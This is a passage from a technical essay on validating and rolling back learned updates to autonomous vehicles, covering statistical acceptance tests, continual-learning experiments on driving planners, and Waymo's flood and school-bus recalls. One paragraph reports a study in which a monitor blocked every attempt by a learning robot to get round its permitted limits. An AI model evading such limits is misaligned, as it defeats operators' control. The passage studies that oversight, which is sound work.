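Most companies would want to run many of these trials in simulation. Zhao and colleagues suggest first checking that the simulator gives about the same failure rate as road tests. In their invented example, a vehicle has near misses in 3.4% of 500 road scenarios and 2.25% of 2,000 simulated ones. These results give only 83% confidence that the two rates agree to within 2 percentage points. They require 95%, so they improve the simulator. This check is weak for rare failures, because a small road sample will usually contain no sinkings, and a simulator that leaves out soft ground would also produce none.

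### Running both versions on the same cases

Testers learn more from each case if they run both the old and new versions on it. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a paper on correcting the output of language models, gives a worked example with 20 cases. The example would work equally well if the cases were road verges.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
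|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 7 | 1 |
| **Old version fails** | 8 | 4 |

McNemar's test uses only the nine cases where the versions disagree. If the change made no difference on balance, each of those would be equally likely to be a fix or a new failure. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8–1, in either direction, would then be 20/512, so p = 0.039. If the testers had run each version on a separate set of 20 cases and got the same pass rates, p would have been 0.054, just above the usual 5% limit.

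McNemar's test gives each fix and each new failure equal weight, so it can favour a bad change. In the earlier table of invented results, the van that learned to avoid all unpaved ground fixed 40 cases and broke 23. The test on the combined results favours this change with p = 0.04, even though the van now avoids every firm verge.

Testing each probe set separately helps, but a non-significant result does not show that a change is safe. If the old version passed all 20 look-alike cases and the new one fails four of them, even a one-sided test gives p = 0.06. The company should instead require evidence that the change did little damage. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) proposes accepting an update only if it improves at least one measure and worsens none by more than a set margin. With a margin of 5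 percentage points, the van would need about 60 look-alike cases without a new failure.

Testers can also spoil a result by adding cases because the first batch was nearly significant. Checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first success raises a 5% error rate to about 14%. *AnyRank* (2026), which compares robot control policies, counts this among the common forms of p-hacking. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) offers a test that spreads the permitted error over all the planned checks. Testers can stop early if one version is clearly better, and they get no verdict if the two are too close. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind, which matters when a robot team can run only 10 to 60.

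### Keeping the old behaviour by default

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, combine these ideas into an acceptance rule for systems that learn from experience.

1. Set a bar, usually the old policy's average score, and a permitted error rate δ, such as 5%.
2. Search one fifth of the recorded runs for the single most promising change.
3. Use the other four fifths to calculate a lower bound on the changed policy's average score.
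4. Adopt the change if the bound reaches the bar. Otherwise keep the old policy.

The split matters because a developer who tests two changes on all the data and adopts whichever passes can be wrong up to 2δ of the time.

If the changed vehicle itself does the test drives and each drive scores between 0 and 1, the strictest of their bounds comes to

lower bound = average − s × √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

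where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of drives. A single incident cannot satisfy this. Nobody can split one incident into two parts, and with n = 1 the last term divides by zero. With δ at 5%, that term is about 8.6/(n − 1), so with nine drives or fewer the bound is below zero however well the vehicle does.

Even with plenty of data, it is hard to show that a change fixes a rare failure, because the old software already scores well. Suppose the old van sinks in 1% of all pull-overs and so scores 0.99. A change that fixes everything and breaks nothing needs 862 faultless drives to show that it beats that score. The 3/n rule requires only about 300, because it relies on each drive being simply a pass or a fail. If the company tests only on soaked verges, where the old van scores perhaps 0.2, 12 faultless drives are enough. But those 12 would show only that the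 change works on soaked verges, and the company would still need separate evidence about the rest of the van's driving.

Thomas and colleagues usually calculate the bound from the old policy's recordings, giving more weight to runs in which the old policy acted as the new one would. If the old policy waits at a passing place 10% of the time and the new one would wait 90% of the time, each recorded wait counts nine times. A run with two such waits counts 81 times, so a few runs can dominate the average. If the van always pulled onto the verge, there are no recorded waits to reweight, and the company has to test the change by driving.

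They tried the rule on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to get up a hill. With 50 recorded runs, the strict bound never allowed a change. It did with 900, or with 400 if they also limited how far the new policy could move from the old one. A looser bound, based on resampling the data, could allow improvements after as few as 50 runs. In principle it can exceed the permitted error rate, but fewer than 0.6% of the Mountain Car approvals were wrong under any of the bounds. All of the bounds assume that future conditions will resemble the recorded ones, which is doubtful when the van tested clay in August and will drive on it in November.

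### When each vehicle accepts many changes

A 5% error rate applies to one decision. If a van tests 20 harmful changes independently, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of accepting at least one. Most proposed changes are probably not harmful. If only two of the 20 are, that chance falls to about 10% for one van, but a fleet of 500 such vans would still accept about 50 harmful changes in total.

When repeated decisions share data, as they often do, even the 64% is not guaranteed. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper on this point. The proven limit on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds is k × δ. For 20 rounds at 5% that is 100%, which is no limit. The company can instead divide its error budget and allow each of 20 decisions 0.25%. This only about doubles the testing, since a bound of 1% then takes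 about 600 clean trials instead of 300. But the company has to know in advance roughly how many changes a vehicle will make.

Many small, permitted losses can also add up to serious damage. Feng and colleagues simulated updates that each made a medical classifier 2.5 points worse on one of two measures and 1.25 points better on the other, swapping the measures each time. Every update stayed within the 5-point margin, but each pair left both measures 1.25 points lower, so 20 updates would lower each measure by 12.5 points. For the van, the measures might be how many soft verges it avoids and how many firm ones it uses.

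Comparing each update only with the version before it consistently allowed this decline. Comparing it with every earlier approved version, under a shared error budget, kept the decline under control. But this stricter policy was not always best. In another simulation, where updates mostly improved before they began to alternate, comparison with the previous version gave the best average performance. The simulations used an unchanging patient population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such error controls can fail when the data change over time, as a van's data do when autumn rain arrives.

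### Trying a change out and taking it back

Since some bad changes will pass the tests, the company also needs ways to limit the harm they do. The cheapest is to run the change in shadow mode, which produces thousands of paired plans from the old and new versions without risk. Someone still has to judge which plan was right wherever the two differ.

The next step is gradual release. Suppose a change makes vans sink in 1% of pull-overs on unpaved ground, and each van makes two such pull-overs a day. If all 500 vans receive the change at once, about ten will sink on the first day. If only five receive it for a week, they will make 70 pull-overs, which gives an even chance of revealing the problem, with less than one sinking expected. If one van learned the lesson on its own, the operator could at first limit the change to empty runs or low speeds.

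Rollback means restoring an earlier software state. An engineer can delete a single map entry or stored case, but if the lesson is in the network's weights, restoring last month's copy also removes everything the van has learned since. The company must also deal with the incident recording, or the van may learn the same bad lesson from it again. The company should decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback, such as two unexplained stops in the lane within a week.

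All of this depends on a record of what each vehicle has learned. A useful entry would hold the software state before and after the change, the recording that prompted it, the test results and the date the change took effect. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes signed records of this kind for robots that keep learning. A fingerprint of the weights no longer matches once the robot learns something, so the paper ties the robot's identity to a signed statement of what it may do. The robot can learn within those limits and logs each change, but only the operator can widen the limits.

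In a software test, a monitor that tracked what each action affected blocked all 32 attempts to get round such limits, while one that checked only the names of actions let 75% through. Qin and colleagues built the system they describe, and they know of no trial that has taken one robot through its whole service life this way. Their limits would not stop the van from learning to avoid all brown ground, because being overcautious requires no new permission. Behavioural tests have to catch that, but they show only what they cover. One of the team's tests did not distinguish between two AI models from different companies, which gave identical answers to all 24 questions.

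### A safety case that keeps up with learning

A safety case written at release may no longer match the vehicle if the vehicle has since changed. Continuous assurance aims to update the safety case along with the system. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) link each claim to its evidence and, where possible, to a monitor that runs during operation. The claim reopens if the monitor detects a broken assumption or if confidence in the claim falls below a threshold such as 0.95. After a software change, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones. If the van sank, the claim that it avoids ground too soft to hold it would reopen. So far the team has built only the pre-deployment part, using a nuclear inspection robot as its example.

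Work on road vehicles is at a similar stage. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) describe a life cycle in which the safety argument begins with the first design and keeps changing after deployment. Their example is a vehicle's response to leaving its operational design domain. Online learning remains a gap, however. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, review earlier assurance methods and note that two of them do not fully cover systems that learn while running.

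A vehicle may learn something new before it has gathered enough evidence to accept the last change. A van that pulls onto unpaved verges twice a day makes about 60 such trials a month. If the trials are independent and the van never sinks, that is enough to put an upper bound of 5% on its failure rate. If it also learns something new every month, and each lesson restarts the count, the bound never falls below 5%. To claim a failure rate under 1%, its developers would have to pause its learning for five months or show that most of its lessons do not affect how it treats verges.

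## Whether learning from rare events damages ordinary driving

If a van's developers could show that learning about clay left the rest of its driving unchanged, they could keep counting its earlier clean trials. That is hard to show for a neural network, because the same weights affect the output in nearly every scene.

### How one lesson reaches other driving

A network learns by gradient descent. The software calculates how the error on a training sample would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts every weight by a small amount to reduce the error. This calculation does not include scenes that are missing from the training data.

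A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose it predicts a penalty for a patch of ground:

penalty = a × brown + b × wet

Here "brown" and "wet" are each 1 or 0. Both weights start at 0, so every surface has a penalty of 0. Then the van sinks into wet brown clay, for which the penalty should have been 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises both weights to 0.1, since both affect this prediction equally. After ten steps on the same sample, the penalty for wet brown clay is 0.89. Dry brown earth and wet asphalt now have a penalty of 0.45 each, although the van has never had trouble on either.

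A bigger model does not solve this by itself. A third weight that applies only to ground that is both brown and wet would let the model penalise only the clay. But if the software trains only on the incident, it raises all three weights equally and stops when each reaches a third, because that already fits the incident perfectly. The model has to train on dry brown earth and wet asphalt too to learn that their penalties should stay at zero.

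Repetition in the training images makes the problem worse. A camera that takes ten images a second records 50 nearly identical images in the five seconds before the wheels stop. Once a large network has fitted the clay in those images, further training can make it fit accidental details, such as the colour of the lorry or the angle of the light. This is overfitting, in which the error on the training samples keeps falling while the error on new scenes rises.

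### Giving the incident extra weight

Suppose the developers add 100 images of dry brown earth and 100 of wet asphalt, all with a correct penalty of 0, to one image of the incident. The incident now barely counts, so they multiply its squared error by a factor k. For the two-weight model, the best fit is

a = b = k / (100 + 2k)

| Weight on the incident (k) | Penalty for wet brown clay | Penalty for dry brown earth or wet asphalt |
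|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

No value of k lets the van learn about clay without also changing how it treats ordinary roads. In the cost formula from the first clay example, a penalty of 0.33 raises the cost of 10 metres of wet asphalt from 10 to 23, so the planner would accept a long detour to avoid an ordinary wet road.

The model with the third weight could fit all the images at any k, given enough training. The damage from giving the incident extra weight therefore depends on whether the network can represent what made the incident different, and whether it trains for long enough, with enough ordinary examples, to learn that difference.

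### Seven updates to two planners

The most thorough test of this on driving software used offline updates. In *Continual Drive*, released in November, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained two planners on successive groups of driving recordings and compared the results with the starting version, which stands in for the planner in service. They re-sorted existing recordings from nuPlan, a public collection of real driving, and no vehicle learned on the road.

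The planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, receive the positions of other road users, a map and a route instead of camera images. The seven groups include starting at traffic lights, waiting for pedestrians and standing in traffic, with between 11,282 and 100,000 samples each. The team compared four ways of updating:

- Full fine-tuning changes every weight.
- Adapters are small modules added to a frozen network, and training changes only them. They amount to 1.6% of PlanTF's parameters and 0.6% of Diffusion Planner's.
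- Replay trains the adapters on each new group together with 512 stored samples from every group already finished.
- Gradient projection trains the adapters but removes the part of each step that would change their response to earlier groups.

The team ran each method on each planner three times, for a total of 24 core runs. Two of the three runs used the same order with different random seeds, and the third used the reverse order. The closed-loop test used 56 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. The table gives the final scores, where 1 is best.

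| Method | PlanTF, forward order | PlanTF, reverse order | Diffusion Planner, forward order | Diffusion Planner, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed version | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.364 | 0.538 | 0.679 |
| Adapters only | 0.378 | 0.454 | 0.318 | 0.776 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.482 | 0.828 | 0.786 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 0.510 | 0.832 | 0.821 |

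No method measurably beat the deployed planner in closed loop. The two scores slightly above 0.823 are well within the margin of error. With only 56 scenarios, the test would reliably detect only changes of about 0.14 to 0.17, so it could miss a modest gain. But when Li and colleagues used 630 scenarios to test the eight final versions from the first forward runs, all eight scored below the deployed version, including Diffusion Planner with replay (0.820 against 0.851).

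The deployed PlanTF passed 32 of the 56 scenarios. Over the 12 PlanTF runs, the updates turned 146 passes into failures (38% of the original passes) and 56 failures into passes (19% of the original failures). For Diffusion Planner, 107 passes became failures and 23 failures became passes. Some of this is noise, because two PlanTF runs that differed only in their random seed could give different results on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

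In 6 of the 12 PlanTF runs, the update lowered open-loop error, meaning the planned path was closer to the human driver's recorded path, but the closed-loop score fell in all 12. With replay in the first forward run, the average distance from the human path fell from 3.56 to 3.03 metres while the closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454. A company that released every update with a lower open-loop error would have released six planners that drove worse than the deployed version.

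Much of PlanTF's loss was not forgetting in the usual sense. Its final change in score splits into two parts:

final change = average change by the time each group was learned + 6/7 × average change afterwards

The factor is 6/7 because no group follows the last one. Across the 12 runs the averages were −0.130 and −0.007, so nearly all the loss was present as soon as PlanTF finished training on a group, even though the test scenarios came from that same group. The usual measure of forgetting compares later performance with performance just after learning, so it would have shown almost no loss. Testers therefore need scores from before the model trains on the first group.

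### Why the latest lesson matters most

Diffusion Planner's largest losses came from training on the "standing in traffic" group. With adapters alone, this training raised the open-loop error on the other six groups by about 8 metres when the group came last and 9.3 metres when it came first. When it came first, training on later groups reversed most of the increase, which is why the adapters-only score in the table is 0.776 in one order and 0.318 in the other. Replay beat adapters alone by 0.51 in the first forward run but by only 0.01 in reverse, so whether replay appears worthwhile depends heavily on which order is tested.

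A vehicle that has just learned from an incident is in a worse position, because the incident is the most recent thing it trained on and it resumes driving before anything has repaired the side effects.

Cutting every group to 10,000 samples halved the damage from training on recordings of standing in traffic, but they still did far more damage than any other group, so the content of the recordings mattered as well as their number. The training method may also have contributed. The official Diffusion Planner weights are a running average taken over training, but Li and colleagues trained without averaging and did not test whether it would have prevented the collapse.

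Training on all seven groups mixed together avoided much of the loss. Diffusion Planner with adapters scored 0.822 this way, and PlanTF with full fine-tuning scored 0.480. Neither beat its deployed version, so training on the groups one after another explains a large part of the damage but not the lack of improvement. In further runs with LoRA, another kind of small added module, four final versions beat the deployed score, but by at most 0.022, which is too small a gain to confirm with this test.

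None of these results measure the effect of a single sinking. Each update used thousands of samples of competent human driving, whereas an update from one incident would use far less data. That could disturb the planner less, or more if the developers gave the incident enough extra weight. Some of the group names are also loose. The "pick-up and drop-off" group, for example, trained only on car parks.

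### Stopping in time

Training for longer on the same few situations can undo its benefits. In *MindDrive*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model by trial and error on 44 routes in the CARLA simulator. In each epoch, the model drove the routes and then trained on the results. It earned +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding, running a red light, missing a stop sign or leaving the route. They call this online reinforcement learning, but it all happened in simulation, so for a vehicle it would be an offline update.

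| Epochs | Routes completed | Overtaking | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.30% | 66.67% | 56.91% |
| 1 | 48.61% | 64.44% | 54.26% |
| 2 | 55.09% | 75.56% | 57.89% |
| 3 | 53.24% | 64.44% | 61.05% |
| 4 | 46.30% | 53.33% | 54.21% |
| 5 | 45.12% | 48.89% | 55.38% |

Training for three epochs past the best point lowered the success rate from 55.09% to 45.12%, below its level before the trial-and-error training began. Overtaking got much worse while obedience to traffic signs hardly changed, so a tester who sampled only junctions with signs could have missed the decline.

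Fu and colleagues blame overfitting to recent drives and forgetting of earlier skills. The pattern fits that explanation, but they ran no experiment to rule out other causes, such as unstable training. They also chose two epochs using the same benchmark on which they report the result, so 55.09% probably overstates the method's performance slightly.

After a moderate amount of training (two epochs), success on routes the model had not practised rose from 54.71% to 59.41%. A penalty that kept the model's decisions close to those it made before the trial-and-error training probably contributed to this gain. Without the penalty, overall success was only 46.73%. Learning from selected situations can therefore improve other driving, but a developer needs broad tests to know when to stop training.

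### Models that keep adapting

Some models keep adjusting their weights to the inputs they receive in use. Those inputs come without correct answers, so many methods for making these adjustments train the model to be more confident in its own predictions. If a prediction is wrong, the update strengthens the mistake, and the next update starts from the altered weights. Over a long run, the model can collapse, meaning that it gives the same few answers whatever the input.

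Most of the evidence comes from image classification. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) ran models on long streams of images whose distortions gradually changed. On the hardest stream, a frozen model classified 14.8% of images correctly. Four of the five methods that adapted without resets did worse, two of them scoring under 2%. On the easiest stream, three of the five beat the frozen model. Adaptation therefore tended to fail in the hardest conditions, where a vehicle would most need it.

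Collapse does not always happen. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no lasting decline in three methods over 256 batches of small images. One of them, TENT, scored 76.4% when a distortion returned, up from 74.4% the first time. But this run was short compared with the streams of Lim and colleagues, which contained tens of thousands of batches.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the newest work, applies the method to driving models. It adjusts about 0.11% of a model's parameters, which takes about 20 milliseconds. When heavy noise or fog degraded the camera images, this restored on average 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30% of the increase in collisions. The team used recorded drives and reset the weights after every scene on one benchmark and after every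 sample on the other. Errors therefore had little time to build up, and the study cannot show what would happen over a day of deliveries.

### What the remedies cost and where they fail

Replay has the strongest record among the driving results. For Diffusion Planner in the first forward run, it cut average forgetting, measured as open-loop error on earlier groups, from 8.76 to 0.32 metres. It needed 19% more training samples than adapters alone and took about 50% longer, on a server shared with other runs. It failed on driving that the memory did not contain. The team never trained on high-speed driving, so the memory held no samples of it, and the error there rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. More than half of that rise came during the first group, before there were any stored samples to replay. A van that stores only last week's deliveries would have the same gap in July, when its memory would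 contain no snow-covered slopes.

Developers can also replay the old model's outputs as training targets. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts openpilot's driving model offline, uses the shipped model's plan as the target for a quarter of the human-driving frames in each batch. Nobody has to label those frames, but as with the off-road robots' replay methods, the new model inherits the old one's mistakes.

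Small added modules are attractive because an engineer can remove them and get the old model back exactly. While they are in place, however, they do not reliably protect ordinary driving, because their output passes through the rest of the network in every scene. In the forward order, Diffusion Planner did worse with adapters alone (0.318) than with full fine-tuning (0.538), although the adapters held less than 1% of the parameters. PlanTF did better with adapters alone. Fu and colleagues found that a single module for both choosing a manoeuvre and drawing the path produced poor paths after trial-and-error training, so they used separate modules for the two tasks and retrained only the one that chooses the manoeuvre.

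Where a change acts may matter more than how many weights it involves, though neither of the following results involves a vehicle. *AcTTA* (2026) leaves the pretrained weights alone and adapts only the activation functions, which set how strongly each unit in the network responds to its input. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) confines updates to a few directions and reports an error of 14.2% after ten rounds on small images, compared with 16.2% to 20.3% for other methods.

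In the two-weight model, gradient projection protects dry brown earth by blocking any change to the weight for "brown", so the whole correction goes to "wet". Dry earth keeps its penalty of 0, but wet asphalt now gets the full penalty of 1. If the software also protects wet asphalt, neither weight can change and the van learns nothing about clay.

Something similar happened in the planner tests. Projection needed under 80 kilobytes of storage, but in a run that Li and colleagues traced closely, half of each adapter could no longer change from the fourth group on. They also compared projection and replay with a crude alternative that trained plain adapters on the first six groups and skipped the standing-in-traffic group. This alternative's open-loop errors differed from those of the two methods by at most 0.13 metres. For this planner, the two methods may therefore have protected old skills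 mainly by preventing new learning. About 10% of the movement in the other half of the adapters was also in directions that projection was supposed to protect, because the optimiser rescales each step after the projection.

Resetting the weights to an earlier state clears accumulated errors but, like a rollback, also discards useful learning. Lim and colleagues therefore reset only when the predictions become unusually concentrated on a few answers, and start with the layers nearest the output. On their hardest stream, one method's accuracy was 12.5% without resets, 15.4% with full resets at fixed intervals and 22.2% with their selective resets. On the easier streams, the fixed-interval resets slightly lowered accuracy.

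*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), a later study, found that resets can do harm. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, the same method scored 24.0% on the hardest stream without resets and 16.0% with selective resets. Lim and colleagues had found the opposite with that type of network, with scores of 14.3% without resets and 28.1% with them. The later study used streams of only 50,000 images, which may have given the model without resets too little time to collapse. A reset helps only if the earlier state is worth returning to, and a reset would return the van to the model that drove into the clay.

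The last option is to keep both models and choose between them. Fang and colleagues do this at every step, accepting new weights only if they would have predicted the vehicle's latest movement better than the old ones. Their tests used movements from recorded drives, but a van that steers itself would be checked against its own decisions. If it pulled onto soaked clay, new weights that predicted exactly that manoeuvre would pass the check, even if the manoeuvre was a mistake.

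Deciding scene by scene whether to apply what was learned limits the damage further. DriveVLA-M0 discards its corrections after each scene, and the off-road system ALTER has a module that selects between models. The van could use the clay-trained model near unpaved verges and the old one everywhere else. It would need room for both models on board and a reliable way to recognise an unpaved verge. Leaves over the clay could stop the selector from recognising the verge, just as they stop the planner from detecting the clay.

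## How software fixes held up after real robotaxi incidents

American regulators have documented several failures of Waymo's robotaxis since 2025 and what happened after the company fixed them. Some of the fixes were offline updates, and others were operating limits, which restrict where or in what weather the cars drive without changing how they drive. These cases are therefore a test of the argument that developers with time to diagnose a failure will draw the right lesson from it. They give no direct evidence about what a car would learn by itself, because none of the fixes was online learning.

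If a failure recurs after a fix, the fix was incomplete. To find out how much the fix helped, an outsider would also need to know how often the cars encountered the situation, and Waymo has published very little about that.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but continued at reduced speed. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek. Nobody was hurt.

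The car had detected the danger, so the fault lay in its response. The recall report defines the defect as slowing but not stopping for floodwater on higher-speed roads. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars out of more of the conditions in which those roads might flood. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles.

Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) calls this change a software update, but the recall report describes only operating limits and lists the final remedy as still in development. NHTSA (2026) replied that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and had to file an amended report. Until that remedy arrived, the cars would presumably have responded to deep water much as before, and the limits were meant to keep them away from it.

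Waymo's cars encountered flooded roads again a month later. During heavy rain in Atlanta, one stalled on North Avenue in water almost up to its headlights. On 20 May, another drove a newspaper reporter through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded.

The interim limits failed to keep Waymo's cars out of deep water while the fix was in development. They applied to "higher-speed" roads, but the recall report gives no speed threshold. If the Atlanta streets were too slow to count, Waymo's rule under-generalised, because water of the same depth is just as dangerous on a slower street, and a wider rule would correct this. If the streets did count, the weather controls reacted too late, and the remedy is faster warnings or a car that stops at deep water.

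Waymo then paused service in six cities, including San Antonio. Traffic Technology Today reports that it had already stopped all service there after the April incident, its longest stoppage in the city up to then. Service had apparently resumed by late May, then stopped again. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes an earlier weather pause, in December 2025, after a flash flood warning.

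### Five cars stopped in San Francisco

On 18 November 2026, 59 millimetres of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918. The mayor said that at least five Waymos had stopped on flooded streets, and the company paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that one car blocked the shallower lane at the corner of Oak and Cole Streets. At Fell Street and Masonic Avenue, Waymo's staff took half an hour to move a car with a passenger into the right-hand lane by remote control. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another car, on Bayshore Boulevard, as disabled.

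These stops may have had different causes. The Fell Street car could still move, so its software had probably stopped it. The Bayshore car may have driven in too deep and broken down, which would repeat the Atlanta failure.

Even a deliberate stop is hard to judge, because it is too cautious only if the car could have crossed the water safely. Stopping short of deep water is correct, though the car may stop in a bad place. Traffic Technology Today reports that a Waymo stalled at water in Austin in early May while human drivers in the next lane got through without difficulty. This is weak evidence of excess caution, because the next lane may have been shallower. Excess caution is more plausible at Oak and Cole, where the Waymo was already in the shallower lane.

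Waymo could settle much of this with data that it probably has or could reconstruct:

- **Depth:** how deep the water was along the car's lane, compared with the depth the car can safely cross.
- **Timing:** where the car was when it first detected the water, and whether it could still have turned off or pulled over.
- **Replay:** what the software from before the April incident would have done with the same sensor recording. If it would have driven on, a later change caused the stop.
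- **Other flooded places:** how many the fleet crossed, avoided or stopped at that morning. Five bad stops in 1,000 such encounters would be a minor problem, but five in 20 would mean that the cars could hardly cope with floods.

It is also unclear what software these cars were running. According to the May recall report, the final remedy was still in development, so the stops could be either a side effect of a new response to water or a weakness the cars had all along.

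Waymo paused its San Francisco service again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, this time before the storm arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews. That is a sensible reason, but cars that stay in the depot during storms produce no evidence about whether they now handle floods better.

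### An update that caused the school bus fault

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for such buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August.

The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus, and made the car drive on.

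An offline update had therefore produced pass-to-fail cases through a feature that had not caused them before, and Waymo's twelve acceptance criteria had evidently not stopped the update. But some violations may have had another cause. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, which was three months before the release.

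The first event that Waymo linked to the fault, which led its cars to pass stopped school buses illegally, happened on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo rolled out the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. It recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around stopped buses.

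On 20 November, the Austin school district complained of five more violations since 5 November, when Waymo had told it that the update was in place. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, because the rollout took until 17 November, but that cannot explain the later violations. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a video from 19 December in which a Waymo slows down but does not stop while an adult and a child cross in front of it. Two more violations followed in January, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another on 25 March.

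### Seven buses in a car park

In early December, the Austin district offered Waymo its buses and a car park for further testing. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. Afterwards, the district's transport director said, "they had another two or three violations."

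The later violations don't show that the trial failed, because the cars involved may have been running the same software as before. Waymo described the trial as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", and any change based on that data would have taken weeks to develop and release.

Even as a test, four hours would have been too short. Suppose each of the two cars approached a stopped bus 15 times an hour, for a total of 120 approaches. If the software wrongly drove on once in every 1,000 approaches, the chance of seeing no violations during the trial would be 0.999^120, or 89%. At the same error rate, a fleet that met 3,000 stopped buses a week would commit about three violations a week.

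Using seven kinds of bus was a good way to vary the appearance of the danger, but a car park doesn't reproduce many of the other conditions on real roads. In the incident that prompted NHTSA's first inquiry, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street and turned left around the front of the bus. Other incidents happened on wide roads where human drivers were also passing the bus. A probe set for this fault would have to vary the road layout, the direction of approach and the behaviour of other traffic, as well as the lights.

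### The remote assistant who answered "No"

In one of the January violations, the car acted correctly at first. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes the incident in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On 12 January, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on a road in Austin with two lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed the bus, the assistant replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

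The software may be partly at fault, because it needed human help with a bus that had flashing lights and two extended stop arms. But the car had stopped, and it moved only after a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. Further training on stopped buses might make such requests rarer, but it would not correct an assistant who misreads the picture or a system that lets one wrong answer override signals the car can detect. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its report does not explain the assistant's answer. The video may have been poor, or the assistant may have rushed.

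A car that learned online from its remote assistants would have stored this scene with the wrong label and might have been less likely to wait at the next bus. Learning by imitating human drivers could go wrong in the same way, since five of them passed the bus that morning.

NHTSA had already recognised that the fault might lie outside the car. In its December letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle" and asked what criteria remote assistants use to decide whether a car may proceed past a stopped bus.

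### Most incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy worked, because, it said, most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete on 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

That is strong evidence that the fix did not end the violations, but it may still have prevented many of them. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 40 weeks of school followed before the query. Even if the fix had cut the weekly rate by three quarters, those 40 weeks would have produced as many incidents as ten weeks at the old rate, slightly more than the nine weeks before the fix. Any growth in Waymo's driving near schools, or closer attention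 from school districts, would have raised the later count further.

The later incidents may also include faults that the update was not meant to correct. The recall concerned cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus and then drove on, while NHTSA's investigation covers any car that passes a bus that is loading or unloading, or about to. The driving software may have generalised well if most of the later violations followed a wrong answer from a remote assistant, but the fix was too narrow if they mostly involved cars arriving from side streets. NHTSA is trying to identify the causes, and its published text doesn't include a breakdown or a count.

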